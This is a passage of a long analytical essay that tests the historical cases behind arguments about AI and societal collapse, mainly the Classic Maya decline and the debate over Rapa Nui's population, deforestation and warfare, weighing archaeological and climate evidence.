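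The definition of collapse is also very broad. The blogger counts any hyperinflation, civil war, or fall in life expectancy to below 65 as a collapse. By that standard Germany collapsed in 1923, when a loaf of bread in Berlin cost 200 billion marks, although it kept the same constitution. The posts also link the end of the British Empire to the pound's loss of 90 per cent of its value between 1950 and 1982. That is about 7.5 per cent inflation a year, and Britain in 1982 had not collapsed by Tainter's or Diamond's definition. A base rate that counts such episodes includes events far more common than the abandonment of a Maya city.

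Another writer, who asked in a short forum post whether humanity has had any near misses, was more cautious. The post covers Mesopotamia, Greece, Rome and the West African empires of Ghana, Mali and Songhai. The writer argues that many people suffered and died in each case and that none of these powers regained its former position, but that none of the collapses came close to ending humanity. The writer calls the frequency of such collapses "unclear", so gives no base rate, and does not discuss AI specifically.

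The writer mainly contrasts past collapses with a global one. Rome carried on much of what Greece had begun, and the world economy absorbed the shock when the Soviet bloc broke up, but a global collapse might leave no outsiders to help or take over. One reader objected that many collapses may not have been catastrophes for the people who lived through them. The writer accepted that some may have done more good than harm, but not that the fall of Rome did.

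### *Goliath's Curse*

Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, has built the most thorough historical case. His *Goliath's Curse* (2025) draws on a catalogue of 300 states spanning five thousand years. Wismayer explains in *Humanity's Endgame* that Kemp uses "Goliath" to mean a hierarchy in which one person or group rules through the ability to inflict violence. Goliaths grow where rulers can seize and store something valuable, such as grain, keep the best weapons for themselves, and stop people from leaving. The elite then compete for status and extract more and more from everyone else. Eventually a shock such as a revolt or drought arrives, and rulers who care mostly about staying in power fail to deal with it.

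One of Kemp's examples is Çatalhöyük, a settlement of mud-brick houses built about 9,000 years ago in what is now Turkey. For a thousand years the houses were much the same size, and men and women ate the same food and did the same work. Then the houses began to differ, and economists estimate that inequality doubled in three centuries. Within a few centuries the inhabitants had gone.

Wismayer reports that signs of growing inequality came before decline in almost every case. But testing the theory also requires knowing how often inequality grew in states that then lasted a long time. Nearly all ancient states were unequal, and their rulers built monuments in good centuries as well as bad ones. At Çatalhöyük, the abandonment came long enough after the change that it could have had many other causes.

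Kemp regards today's interconnected world as a single Goliath. Data is now one of the resources worth looting, a few people can monopolise weapons such as autonomous drones, and mass surveillance makes escape harder than ever. He also lists AI as a threat, alongside nuclear weapons, natural or engineered plagues and climate change. The notes to his interview with El Podcast describe inequality as the engine of fragility and AI as an "accelerant", so AI speeds up a process that began long before it. He thinks the most likely outcome is "self-termination", a self-inflicted collapse on an unprecedented scale.

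Kemp expects greedy elites to bring down today's society largely because he thinks they brought down earlier states. But he does not rely on the older accounts of collapse. Wismayer, summarising the book, calls Diamond's account of Rapa Nui debunked, and Kemp argues that collapse has often been good for ordinary people. Skeletons show that people in the Mediterranean began to grow taller again after Rome's decline. In Somalia, by his figures, extreme poverty fell by 20 per cent and maternal deaths by 30 per cent in the decade after the government fell in 1991.

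If that is right, it is not obvious why anyone should dread the next collapse. Kemp answers that humanity has been climbing a ladder without rungs, so the higher it goes, the further it has to fall. Past societies did not have nuclear weapons or depend on one another as much as ours do. He therefore treats the past as a good guide to whether our society will fall, but a poor guide to what the fall would be like. The 300 past states can provide evidence about whether our society will fall, but his claim that the fall would be worse than earlier ones needs separate evidence.

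Kemp also describes a "Silicon Goliath", a future in which algorithmic systems crush democracy and freedom. That future doesn't require a collapse, so it is closer to gradual disempowerment than to the rest of his book. *‘Goliath’s Curse’* (2026), a review in Resilience, accepts most of the history but complains that Kemp fails to identify a way forward. Kemp does make proposals, including citizens' juries for major decisions and a $10 million limit on personal wealth.

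### The three famous cases

Writers on AI risk seldom mention the Maya, Easter Island or the end of the Bronze Age, even in 2025 and 2026, and those who do seldom rely on them much. Archaeologists could revise their accounts of all three without affecting most of these arguments. Such revisions matter more for general claims about why states fail, such as Kemp's about inequality. Some writers instead compare the social effects of human-level AI with what colonialism did to indigenous societies. In that comparison, a more powerful outsider does the damage, so the argument doesn't depend on the victims' own mistakes.

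*The Easter Island Collapse*, an entry in the online You On AI Field Guide, presents the ecocide thesis as fact. It says the islanders cut down every tree and so destroyed the resources they lived on, and it explains this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by taking more, whatever the others do, and everybody ends up worse off. People often describe the race between AI companies in the same way. Whether they are right depends on the companies' incentives, not on whether the ecocide thesis is true.

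*The Parabolic Collapse Scenario* (RealClearHistory, 2024), an essay that mentions AI alongside biotechnology and autonomous systems, uses the Bronze Age collapse as a warning. The parallel is loose because the essay describes a decline in advanced technologies after that collapse, while the problem it identifies today is technology advancing faster than society can adapt.

Systemic risk researchers Kemp and Cline argue in *Systemic Risk and Resilience* that growing interconnection and inequality had left the Bronze Age kingdoms vulnerable to climate change, war, rebellion and earthquakes. In their account, the loss of important cities then disrupted trade and cut the states' revenue, which led to more rebellion and war. Galaitsi, Trump and colleagues, in *Navigating the precipice*, likewise propose that the network linking these societies amplified the threats to them until one failure set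 off another.

This is very nearly Kasirzadeh's sequence, with kingdoms in place of computer systems, and it would fit her hypothesis better than the Flash Crash does. As a precedent, the period would support every step except the last, which it would count against because many of the Bronze Age states recovered.

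## What happened to the Classic Maya?

During the Classic period, from about AD 250 to 900, the Maya lived in dozens of rival kingdoms across what is now southern Mexico, Guatemala, Belize and western Honduras. Each kingdom had a holy king, who put up carved stones to record his accession and the enemies he had captured. Many of these stones carry a date in the Long Count, a calendar that counts days from a fixed starting point, so we often know the exact day a king dedicated a stone, though we know much less precisely when his subjects left.

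In the older account, the Maya outgrew their land and cut down the forest, drought struck, and they suddenly abandoned their cities. García Barrios (2023), in *What really caused the collapse of the Maya civilization?*, still lists power struggles, drought and overpopulation as the suspected causes. According to Mexico News Daily's *A history of the Maya*, archaeologists and the public believed for much of the twentieth century that later Maya states were a sorry remnant.

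Part of this story is true. People left most of the great cities in the southern lowlands (the rainforest in and around northern Guatemala), and trees grew over them. But the abandonment took well over a century, some towns prospered in the meantime, and new capitals rose in the north.

### One kingdom at a time

Kings in different cities stopped putting up monuments at different times. The last known date from Palenque, in the west, is 799. At Copán, in Honduras, a sculptor began an altar for a new king in 822 and left most of it blank. The last dated stone at Tikal, one of the largest southern cities, is from 869, and the last in the south, at Toniná, is from 909.

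A city could still have residents after it stopped putting up monuments. *Classic Maya landscape adaptation*, a study of the upper Belize River valley, where farmers lived around four main centres, found that political breakdown and population loss began around 750, as droughts worsened. They ended about ten generations later, around 1000, with the complete collapse of the kingdoms and a crash in population. At Caracol, elsewhere in Belize, people left the 141-foot main palace around 900, according to Ruppel Shell (2026), in *Archaeologists at This Ancient Maya Metropolis in the Forest of Belize*. Nobody in Belize has built anything taller since. Across the central interior, people moved out between about 830 and 1200, and forest covered fields and reservoirs that had supported them for more than a thousand years.

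In the Puuc hills of north-western Yucatán, construction peaked from 650 to 800 and again from 850 to 925, according to James, Carolin and colleagues in *Classic Maya response to multiyear seasonal droughts in Northwest Yucatán, Mexico* (2025). During the second peak, the north was growing while the south was emptying. Drought alone can't easily explain this. The north-west of the peninsula gets only 300 to 600 millimetres of rain a year, against 1,200 to 1,600 in the south-east, so if lack of rain had been enough to destroy a Maya kingdom, the northern ones should have fallen first.

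Some places did empty quickly. The people of Kiuic, a Puuc town, left around 880 without their grinding stones and other valuable kitchen tools, according to Archaeology Magazine's *New Thoughts on the Maya City of Kiuic* (2013). George Bey, one of the excavators, called the residents the Maya middle class and said they "were doing well". Grinding stones are heavy, so the owners may have expected to come back for them.

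### How many people disappeared?

Scholars who defend the word "collapse" can point to how far the population fell. In his book, Diamond put the peak population of central Petén, the heart of the southern lowlands, at between 3 million and 14 million, and the population when the Spanish arrived in the 1520s at about 30,000. Even if the lower peak figure were ten times too high, the population would still have fallen by 90%. Newer research has tended to raise estimates of the peak, which makes the loss to be explained larger. Plaisance (2025), in *Ancient Maya population may have topped 16 million, Tulane research shows*, reports an estimate of up to 16 million for the Classic Maya as a whole.

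These figures do not show how many people died early and how many moved away. They also span about seven centuries, and smallpox had probably reached Guatemala shortly before the Spanish did, so part of the loss may be unrelated to the decline of the Classic cities.

A loss on this scale may not have felt like a disaster to the people living through it. Suppose a village of a hundred people loses an average of just over 1 per cent of its population a year, because slightly more people die or leave than are born or arrive. After two centuries, about ten people are left. If villages across a region shrank at this rate, archaeologists would find that the region had lost 90 per cent of its people, though a villager might have seen a few families go in a lifetime.

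In the south-west, the end was violent. Enemies defeated the king of Dos Pilas in 761, and the people who remained tore stone from the palaces to build defensive walls across the main plaza. Around 800, attackers killed more than thirty nobles at Cancuén and left their bodies in a cistern. About ten years later, raiders burned the centre of Aguateca, where the archaeologist Takeshi Inomata found pots and tools still on the floors of elite houses.

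War was not new, however. An inscription at Naranjo records the burning of another town, Witzna, in 697, when Maya kingship was at its height. So war by itself does not explain why the southern kingdoms failed when they did.

*Drought-Induced Civil Conflict Among the Ancient Maya* explains that Maya kingdoms had been forming, expanding and then fragmenting since the middle of the first millennium BC, while new centres took over. The end of the Classic period was different because nobody built cities of comparable size in the southern interior again. This is the best reason for calling it a collapse, and it doesn't depend on a precise population estimate.

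### What the caves and lakes show about drought

Researchers have looked for Maya droughts mainly in stalagmites and lake mud. James and colleagues used a stalagmite from a cave near Tecoh, in Yucatán, that grew about a millimetre a year. Its layers preserve the chemistry of the water that dripped on them. Wet-season rain in this region normally contains less of a heavy form of oxygen than dry-season rain, so a layer unusually high in heavy oxygen throughout points to poor summer rains that year. The team drilled about twelve samples from each layer, 2,449 in all, which let them tell a bad wet season from a merely dry year.

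They then counted the layers and used the radioactive decay of uranium to match the count to calendar years, with an error of at most six years. Between 871 and 1021 they found eight droughts, each with at least three unusually dry wet seasons in a row. The longest lasted thirteen years, from 929 to 942. No drought in the region's written records from 1500 to 1900 lasted more than ten years.

James and colleagues cite an estimate that several missed wet seasons in a row would cut the number of edible plant species available by 89 per cent, with maize, beans and squash all failing. They also note that famines under Spanish rule killed between 20 and 50 per cent of the Maya population, but the Maya were then also paying colonial tribute and suffering from European diseases. The team could not convert the stalagmite's oxygen values into millimetres of rain. They defined a drought by how far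 a wet season differed from the stalagmite's average, so some of their eight droughts may have been milder than a complete failure of the rains.

Uxmal, the main Puuc city, lies 51 kilometres from the cave. Its inscriptions run from 895 to 907. The team dates three droughts to 893–897, 899–905 and 912–916, so the last inscription falls between the second and third. But the team dated the droughts by counting the layers, so any error moves all three together. The last inscription would fall inside the second drought if the true dates were six years later, and inside the third if they were six years earlier. We can say that Uxmal's scribes stopped work during roughly 25 years of repeated drought, but not that any particular drought stopped them.

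Uxmal's government seems to have broken down around 950, soon after the thirteen-year drought. Puuc towns had no rivers or natural wells and stored rain in reservoirs and cisterns, which would have been little use after a decade of poor rains. Drought is a convincing part of the explanation here. The stalagmite is much less useful for the south, because its record begins in 871, after kings had put up their last known monuments at Palenque, Copán and Tikal.

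Yok Balum cave in Belize is a better source for the south. In *Decline in seasonal predictability potentially destabilized Classic Maya societies*, Braun, Breitenbach and colleagues (2023) found that severe drought struck there between 700 and 800 and that the rains became harder to predict. Maya farmers burned off their fields in the dry season and had to plant them before the rains began. If the rains came a month late, the seed could die even in a year with plenty of rain. Braun and colleagues date the first political breakdown and population loss to the same century. They describe the process as gradual and do not think drought alone caused it.

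Evidence from Itzan, in south-western Guatemala, complicates matters further. In November 2025 Gwinneth, Johnston and colleagues published an analysis of four kinds of chemical evidence in mud that built up in a lake there over about 3,300 years. Carbon in the wax from ancient leaves indicates how much maize grew nearby, and hydrogen in the same wax reflects how wet the climate was. Soot compounds come from fires, and compounds from human faeces give a rough idea of how many people lived around the lake.

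Between about 1550 and 50 BC, people at Itzan burned a lot of land and grew a lot of maize. From about AD 350 to 950, there were more people but fewer fires, which suggests a move to more intensive farming. Hydrogen isotope data showed no strong sign of drought at any point. According to Biogeosciences' *New BG Letter* (2025), the researchers concluded that the decline in this area probably had more to do with social, political or regional causes than with local drought. *Reconstructing human-environment interactions in the Maya lowlands using lipid biomarkers* (2026) repeats the finding.

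The result is strong evidence against a drought lasting many decades at Itzan. It is weaker evidence against one lasting five or ten years, because leaf wax can sit in soil for a long time before rain washes it into a lake, which blurs short events. Itzan is in the same part of Guatemala as Dos Pilas and Aguateca, so an obvious alternative is that it had adequate rain but lost its people because neighbouring kingdoms were at war and its trading partners had gone.

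### Did people leave because the rain came back?

Douglas Kennett, an archaeologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, was for years a leading advocate of the drought explanation. In October 2025, he, Weston McCool and colleagues published a model of Maya cities that suggests a different explanation. They wanted to know why farmers, who do best when they live near their fields, had crowded into cities.

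Pittwire's *What really led to the decline of Maya kingdoms?* (2025) explains that the team combined rainfall records from caves and lakes, inscriptions about wars and royal events, and thousands of radiocarbon dates. Some of the dates came from terraces, canals and reservoirs, which showed when people were investing in farming. The team also used the number of dates from each period as a rough guide to population, assuming that more people leave more material to date.

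Kennett and his colleagues found no simple link between rainfall and the fate of cities. In the earlier droughts people gathered in cities, which had reservoirs and protection from enemies. Kennett said in UC Santa Barbara's *Why Classic Maya cities rose and fell* that he was most surprised to find that "the abandonment of cities occurred under improving climatic conditions". By then the land around the cities was worn out, and better rain had made the countryside a good place to live again. People there would also have had more freedom.

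Suppose a family on irrigated land near a city harvests ten sacks of maize every year, gives three to its lord and keeps seven. In the forest it would harvest five sacks in a dry year and nine in a wet one, and keep them all. The family is better off near the city while the drought lasts, but better off leaving when the rain returns. In this version of events, the city empties because its people can live better elsewhere, and the lord is the one who suffers.

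This explanation is attractive, but radiocarbon dates are an uneven record of population. Excavators have dug far more in cities than in the countryside, and a family in a thatched hut leaves less to date than a gang of labourers building a reservoir. If people moved out to farms, the number of dates would fall even if the population did not. The model may therefore be better at showing when people stopped building than where they went.

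The model also doesn't fit every city. Chichén Itzá flourished between 942 and 1022, when droughts were rarer, although on a simple reading of the model people should have been leaving. Kennett was also one of the researchers who linked the first southern losses to drought in Belize between 700 and 800. Both findings could be right if different cities emptied for different reasons, but then the model is not a general explanation of the Maya collapse. The model does show that empty cities are not by themselves evidence of mass death.

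### The fire at Ucanal

Ucanal, in northern Guatemala, was the capital of the K'anwitznal kingdom. Early in the ninth century, some of the city's people opened the tomb of earlier rulers, burned the bodies and ornaments, and dumped the remains in the rubble of a pyramid they were enlarging. Metcalfe (2024) reports that the remains included thousands of ruined ornaments. Stephen Houston, a Maya specialist at Brown University who took no part in the excavation, told CNN in a story carried by KEYT that the deposit was "clearly linked to royalty".

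The fire coincided with the arrival of a new ruler, Papmalil, who may have been a foreigner. *A pivot point in Maya history* (Halperin, Perea Carrera et al., 2024) interprets the burning as a public ceremony to do away with the old dynasty. The paper calls it a revolutionary moment from which the kingdom remade itself, rather than part of a general collapse.

Later events support them. The Institute of Maya Studies describes Ucanal as one of the places that prospered between about 810 and 1000, while people were leaving other southern towns. According to *Dramatic burning of royal remains reveals Maya regime change* (2024), sculptors under Papmalil and afterwards made a new kind of monument that emphasized ties between political equals. Older monuments usually showed one king towering over his captives.

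"Revolutionary" may be too strong. A new ruler who burns his predecessors' bones is announcing that their line is finished, but he could do that after an ordinary coup, without any support from the farmers. We can't tell from the deposit who watched. The city's best period also lasted only until about 1000. Still, Ucanal shows that a southern kingdom could lose its dynasty and thrive for a century and a half or more afterward, and that the end of a royal line and the emptying of a city were separate events.

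### Houses among the ruins

Several recent studies concern people who stayed behind or came back. A survey of 294 settlements in Belize found that Maya cities there did not all disappear in the same way, according to Los Andes' *Una terrible sequía destruyó todas las civilizaciones a su alrededor*, a newspaper report from September 2026. Sória (2026), in *Seca não explica sozinha colapso dos Maias, aponta estudo*, reports that drought alone does not explain the decline and that the researchers also examined political instability and migration. The Los Andes headline exaggerates the effect of drought by claiming that it destroyed all the civilisations around the Belize communities while they survived for more than 900 years.

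*Maya Postclassic persistence in the Birds of Paradise Wetland Fields, Belize*, a 2026 paper by Lara Sánchez-Morales and colleagues, describes how one wetland community got through the period after 800 by building platforms of earth, stone and wood beside a river. The water gave them fish, farmland and a route for canoes. Eos reports that excavators found hundreds of blades made of obsidian, a volcanic glass that probably came from hundreds of kilometres away. That is far more than at nearby sites, so long-distance trade continued after the kings had gone.

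Aké, in Yucatán, had as many as 19,000 people around 900. Archaeologists used to think it was empty after its government fell. *People Continued to Live in Maya City After Its Collapse* (Saraceni 2026) reports that Roberto Rosado-Ramirez and colleagues have now found traces of 96 small structures inside its walls. People built with poles and thatch on top of the old plazas and roads, and reused stones from fallen buildings. They ground maize, wove cloth and burned incense at small shrines. Pottery dates the houses to between about 1100 and 1550, and the Spanish probably removed the last residents between 1567 and 1580.

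This is good evidence that people were living at Aké centuries after its rulers fell. But if all 96 structures were houses, occupied at the same time by five people each, the population was 480, or about 2.5 per cent of the earlier figure. More people may have lived outside the walls. The first of these houses dates from two centuries after the city's peak, so their builders may have been newcomers. Aké supports both sides of the argument over "collapse", because the city lost nearly all its people but a community lived in its ruins for some 450 years.

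The Cochuah region, further east, followed a similar pattern. *The Late Terminal Classic in the Cochuah Region* (Shaw 2023) describes eight round pole-and-thatch buildings put up just after most people had left. Small groups were living in the residential areas of the old towns and on scattered hillocks among the fields.

Some Maya in Belize were still performing rituals at deserted sites centuries after the Classic cities fell, according to Belizehub's *Ancient Maya Rituals Continued at Abandoned Belize Sites, New Study Finds* (2026). So they remembered the old cities, even though they had no wish to live in them.

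### Chichén Itzá, Mayapán and the Maya today

Chichén Itzá was the most powerful of the northern capitals. Its older quarter declined during the droughts of the late 800s and early 900s, but the city recovered and flourished until late in the tenth century. James and colleagues suggest that it coped better than Uxmal because it collected tribute from much of central and northern Yucatán and could trade with central Mexico. A bad harvest in one district mattered less to rulers who could take food from another. The city may also have been lucky, since only three multi-year droughts struck between 942 and 1022, and they were more than ten years apart.

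Chichén Itzá's power ended by about 1050. The stalagmite near Tecoh stopped growing between about 1021 and 1070, perhaps because water stopped dripping onto it, and a stalagmite in Belize points to a very severe drought at the time. Rivals also played a part. National Geographic's *Why the idea that the Maya civilization ‘collapsed’ is wrong* describes how family clans overthrew the city's rulers and then joined with others to found a new capital, Mayapán, by the twelfth century. Surveys of the area around Mayapán suggest that the countryside was full of people before the northern cities fell and that many of them stayed throughout, so the new capital could draw on them.

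Mayapán was the largest Maya capital of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries. It broke apart between 1400 and 1450, when violence in the city increased along with drought. *Drought-Induced Civil Conflict Among the Ancient Maya* argues that the drought worsened existing feuds between factions. The region adapted, and Maya towns, markets and ruling families were still there when the Spanish arrived in the early sixteenth century.

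The Spanish took the last highland capitals around 1524. In Petén, where the Classic collapse had been most severe, the Itzá kept an independent kingdom on a lake island until 1697. More than six million Maya are alive today, according to Popular Science.

### What ended, and how quickly

The clearest loss was divine kingship. Later Maya states still had rulers, some of them rich, but fewer people seem to have treated them as holy. *Classic Maya Divine Kingship from the Perspective of the Postclassic* (2021) discusses evidence from northern Belize, where new burial customs suggest that religion had come to centre on a sacred office that the ruler did not hold. Unlike a Classic king, such a ruler would have had to share authority with a priest. Scholars still disagree about whether this change came mainly from within Maya society or from outside.

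Different parts of Maya life changed at very different speeds:

| What changed | When | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Royal monuments in the south | About 760 to 909 | Often within one reign in a given city; about 150 years across the region |
| Cities of the southern interior | About 750 to 1200 | A single attack at Aguateca; several generations in most places |
| Population of the upper Belize River valley | About 750 to 1000 | A long decline, then a crash |
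| Power of Chichén Itzá | By about 1050 | A few decades |
| Maize farming, weaving and Maya languages | Still in use | Gradual change, with no break |

Under Tainter's definition, many individual kingdoms collapsed, but the southern lowlands as a whole only declined. Under Diamond's, the whole region collapsed, and under McAnany and Yoffee's, none of it did. The choice of region matters more here than the choice of definition, because someone who studies Aguateca will see a catastrophe, while someone who studies Yucatán will see one capital replace another.

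Whatever happened to the kings also affected ordinary households. In central Petén, these households kept small clay figurines, and Halperin (2017) found in *Temporalities of Late Classic to Postclassic (ca. AD 600–1521) Maya Figurines* that the figurines' style changed abruptly between about 830 and 1000.

The evidence on diet is harder to interpret. *Profiling the diets of Classic Maya communities living in Southeastern Petén* cites earlier work in which diets changed in the central lowlands but stayed much the same at Copán, on the coast and in the north. Diamond used Copán as his main example of Maya farmers ruining their land and going hungry. A stable diet there does not refute him, because bone chemistry shows what kinds of food people ate but not whether they had enough.

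## What happened on Rapa Nui?

Rapa Nui is especially important in Diamond's book because the island is so remote that only the islanders seemed responsible for what went wrong there. It covers only 164 square kilometres, and the nearest inhabited island, Pitcairn, is 1,900 kilometres away. Polynesian voyagers, the ancestors of today's Rapanui, settled it around 1200. Over the following centuries, the islanders carved hundreds of giant stone figures called moai and stood many of them on stone platforms called ahu.

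According to the ecocide thesis, which Diamond made famous, the islanders then destroyed their own society before any European saw it. The population grew to perhaps 15,000. They cut down the palm forest to make gardens and move statues. Without trees, the soil eroded, harvests shrank, and nobody could build good canoes for fishing at sea. Famine, war and some cannibalism followed. In the 1600s most of the population died and statue carving stopped abruptly.

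A Dutch fleet under Jacob Roggeveen reached the island in April 1722. European visitors over the rest of that century estimated the population at between 1,500 and 3,000. Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024) point out in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* that if 15,000 people had once lived there, the population had fallen by 80 to 90 per cent. But 15,000 is an estimate, and Roggeveen would have seen much the same thing if the population had grown slowly to 3,000 and never crashed.

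### Did most of the islanders die before 1722?

Moreno-Mayar and colleagues looked for signs of a population crash in the DNA of 15 islanders whose remains are in a Paris museum. Collectors took the remains from the island in the 1870s and 1930s. The team estimates that the islanders were born around 1800 on average, after the supposed crash in the 1600s but before slave raids devastated the island in the 1860s. If only a tenth of the population had survived the crash, everyone born later would descend from those few survivors, and certain genetic variants would turn up together much more often than in a population that had never shrunk.

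The team simulated many possible histories of the island and compared the DNA that each would produce with the real genomes. Every history included a small founding population, and some included a later drop in numbers. The best match had no later drop, and histories in which the islanders lost half their number or more fitted badly. This is strong evidence against a fall from 15,000 people to 3,000, but it does not exclude a fall from 3,000 to 2,000. The number of islanders also remains unknown, because geneticists estimate an "effective" population size, which follows rises and falls but does not convert reliably into a headcount.

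*Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis* (Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues, 2024) estimates the island's population from how much food the islanders could grow. The island's soil is poor, so farmers covered it with stones or mixed broken rock into it. The rock kept moisture in, protected plants from wind and extreme temperatures, and added minerals. Earlier researchers used satellite images to estimate that these rock gardens covered 4.9 to 21.1 square kilometres, but they mistook some roads, lava flows and vegetation for gardens.

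Davis and colleagues trained a computer model on gardens they had recorded on the ground, then applied it to infrared satellite images, which are better for distinguishing types of rock and soil. The model classified about 82 per cent of its test samples correctly and found only 0.76 square kilometres of rock gardens on the island. The team calculated that these gardens could have fed at most 3,901 people on sweet potatoes. They then averaged their high and low estimates and added 50 per cent for fish and other crops, which gave a population of about 3,000, matching the European reports.

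However, the calculation seems to contain a tenfold error. An area of 0.76 square kilometres is 76 hectares, but the study's population estimates use 760. With 76 hectares, the gardens could have fed at most about 390 people, and the final estimate falls from 3,000 to about 300. European visitors reported five to ten times that many people. Either the islanders got most of their food from somewhere else, or the survey missed most of the gardens. Either way, the area of the surviving gardens is a poor guide to how many people the island could support, so the study is weak evidence against a population of 15,000.

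Other archaeologists had already criticised the survey on different grounds. Archaeology's *How Many People Lived on Rapa Nui?* reports objections that the survey missed known gardens, including some on the slopes of a large volcano, and ignored other kinds of farming. Christopher Stevenson, who has studied the gardens, told Science News that the paper significantly underestimates both the gardens and the population, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Easter Island Did Not Collapse From Overuse of Resources After All*. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that modern building and ploughing have destroyed some gardens, and that islanders may not have used all the others at the same time.

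Archaeologists also use radiocarbon dates to track the island's population, assuming, as in the Maya studies, that more people leave behind more material to date. Two teams reached opposite conclusions from many of the same dates. Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2020), in *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society*, used 244 dates from 95 sites and found two declines before European contact, from 1430 to 1550 and from 1640 to 1700. A simple model of population growth explained 61 per cent of the variation in their data. When they let the number of people the island could feed vary with forest cover or climate, the figure rose to 90 per cent.

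*Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* (DiNapoli, Crema and colleagues, 2021) argues in reply that the first decline is probably an illusion. The curve that converts carbon measurements into calendar years is steep from about 1375 to 1500, which creates an artificial spike when dates are added up in one common way. The drop after the spike then looks like a fall in population. DiNapoli and colleagues also object that Lima's team counted a single settlement, Anakena, as about 15 sites, and included about 70 dates from ceremonial places, which are weak evidence of population size.

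For their own analysis, DiNapoli and colleagues used 201 dates from 47 locations where people had lived or farmed. They tested four models, which allowed for effects of forest loss, climate, both or neither, and ran 250,000 simulations of each. In the best-fitting versions of all four models, the population grew steadily until 1722. But none of the models could have shown a war that killed half the islanders, because in each one the population grows towards a limit that only forest cover or climate can lower. The real dates did stay within the range that the models predicted, so they can be explained without such a war. DiNapoli and colleagues admit that they had too few dates to tell which of the four models was best.

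The archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo co-authored both the garden survey and this radiocarbon study, and they had taken a side long before. Hunt (2007) had already argued that deforestation neither caused a population collapse nor coincided with one. The later studies are therefore not independent of each other, though that does not make them wrong. The geneticists are a separate group and used a different kind of evidence, so their result should count for more than either of theirs. It makes a crash on the scale Diamond described very unlikely.

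### What destroyed the forest?

All sides in this debate agree that the islanders lost their forest. Archaeology's *Invasive Rats May Have Contributed to Deforestation of Rapa Nui* (2025) gives an estimate of about 15 million palms on the island before people arrived. When Europeans came in 1722, they saw only a few isolated trees among grass and shrubs. The palm species is now extinct.

Part of the explanation is that the settlers brought rats, which ate the palms' nuts. Hunt and Lipo (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Polynesian Rats (Rattus exulans) in Rapa Nui*, calculate that the palms could not have replaced themselves once rats were eating 95 per cent of their seeds. In their model, a single pair of rats could have more than 11 million descendants alive within 50 years. That is about 670 rats per hectare, so the number is best treated as a sign of how fast rats can breed, not as an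 estimate of how many there were.

Rats ate the seeds, and people felled the grown trees, mostly to make room for crops. People also burned the vegetation to enrich the soil. The two causes made each other worse. If people fell 1 per cent of a stand of 1,000 palms every year and seedlings replace the felled trees, the stand can last indefinitely. If rats eat nearly all the seeds, the same rate of felling leaves 18 palms after 400 years, even though people never fell more than ten in a year.

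It is still uncertain how much of the palm loss rats caused. Binghamton University, where Lipo works, suggests that they may have played the greater part. Lima and colleagues found that the size of the human population best explained the decline in palm pollen in the island's lake mud, and concluded that demand for farmland was the main cause. Palms also disappeared faster in some places than in others. They disappeared around one wetland between 1520 and 1620, but the clearance around the crater lake of Rano Kao took from about 1350 to 1800.

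On either account, the forest would not have disappeared without the settlers, since they brought the rats. The rats matter more for the lesson Diamond drew. He wondered what the islander who cut down the last palm was thinking. If rats had stopped the palms from reproducing centuries earlier, people might never have faced an obvious choice between saving the forest and destroying it, because each generation would have grown up with slightly fewer trees than the one before.

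Researchers disagree about whether losing the forest hurt the islanders. Lima and colleagues argue that clearing it caused widespread erosion between 1200 and 1650 and a loss of fresh water and soil nutrients. DiNapoli and colleagues reply that the erosion was not catastrophic, that palms were never an important food, and that farmers soon replaced the forest with more productive gardens.

There is a similar disagreement about canoes. Marshall's *What really happened on Easter Island?* quotes Lipo, who says that palm trunks were useless for building them because palms are "big, floppy things". Diamond thought that the islanders had used other large trees, which also disappeared. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues accept that a shortage of wood eventually ended long voyages. But islanders did not stop eating seafood. Davis and colleagues cite studies of their bones that suggest 35 to 45 per cent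 of their diet came from the sea. They could have caught much of this from the shore or in small boats.

### Did the islanders fight a ruinous war?

Thousands of stemmed obsidian blades called mata'a lie scattered across the island, and supporters of the ecocide thesis took them for spearheads from a long war. Lipo, Hunt and two colleagues tested this idea in a 2016 paper, *Weapons of war?*, by measuring the outlines of more than 400 blades. The shapes varied a great deal, and few had the sharp point needed to pierce a body. The team concluded that most were general-purpose tools, used for tasks such as cutting up plants. The blades are therefore poor evidence of mass warfare, but they don't show that the island was peaceful, because they could also have been used to cut people.

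Much of the other evidence for war comes from oral history. Hunt called these accounts contradictory and criticised other scholars for trusting them too readily. Outsiders wrote most of them down after the 1860s, when the great majority of the islanders had already died or left. The stories of hunger, killing and a ruined society could preserve memories of the 1600s, but they could also reflect the much more recent catastrophe that the storytellers and their parents had lived through.

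The toppled statues are weaker evidence for the old story than they first seem. In 1722 Roggeveen saw moai standing on their platforms, with islanders lighting fires in front of them and bowing their heads. When the surgeon J. Linton Palmer landed in 1868, he found that many "had been thrown down in all directions", as Marshall reports. So people still honoured the statues several decades after the supposed collapse, and pulled down at least some of them after Europeans had arrived.

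The ecocide thesis also predicts that monument building ended suddenly in the 1600s. In a 2020 paper, DiNapoli, Hunt, Lipo and a colleague examined radiocarbon dates from the platforms. According to a later summary by a team of climate researchers, they found that construction peaked between 1350 and 1450, then declined slowly from 1550 until the eighteenth century. DiNapoli and colleagues stress that building continued, while Lima and colleagues describe the same curve as a boom followed by a long slump. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither settles the argument about population, because people can build fewer platforms without their numbers falling.

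Nearly all the moai came from a single quarry, in the crater of Rano Raraku. In late 2025 Lipo and his colleagues published a three-dimensional model of the quarry, made from more than 11,000 drone photographs. They identified about 30 separate work areas, which suggests that different clans carved their own statues without a central authority. This would count against any theory that a single powerful chief wasted the island's labour, but less against Diamond's, which blamed competition between the chiefs of rival clans. The model cannot establish when carving stopped.

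Farming at the quarry is better evidence of continuity. *Identification of breadfruit and South American crops*, a study of starch left by ancient plants, cites excavations indicating that people cultivated the quarry's slopes from the fourteenth century until the early nineteenth. Farming there would therefore have continued through any collapse in the 1600s.

### A drought and a change of religion

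The best remaining case for serious trouble before 1722 is that the island suffered a drought. In *Prolonged drought on Rapa Nui during the decline of megalithic monument construction*, Stein, Curtin and colleagues measured hydrogen in ancient leaf wax from two wetlands, the same kind of climate evidence used at the Maya site of Itzan. The wax from both wetlands indicates that the climate became drier around 1550. The team estimates that from then until about 1720, the island received 600 to 800 millimetres less rain a year than in the previous three centuries.

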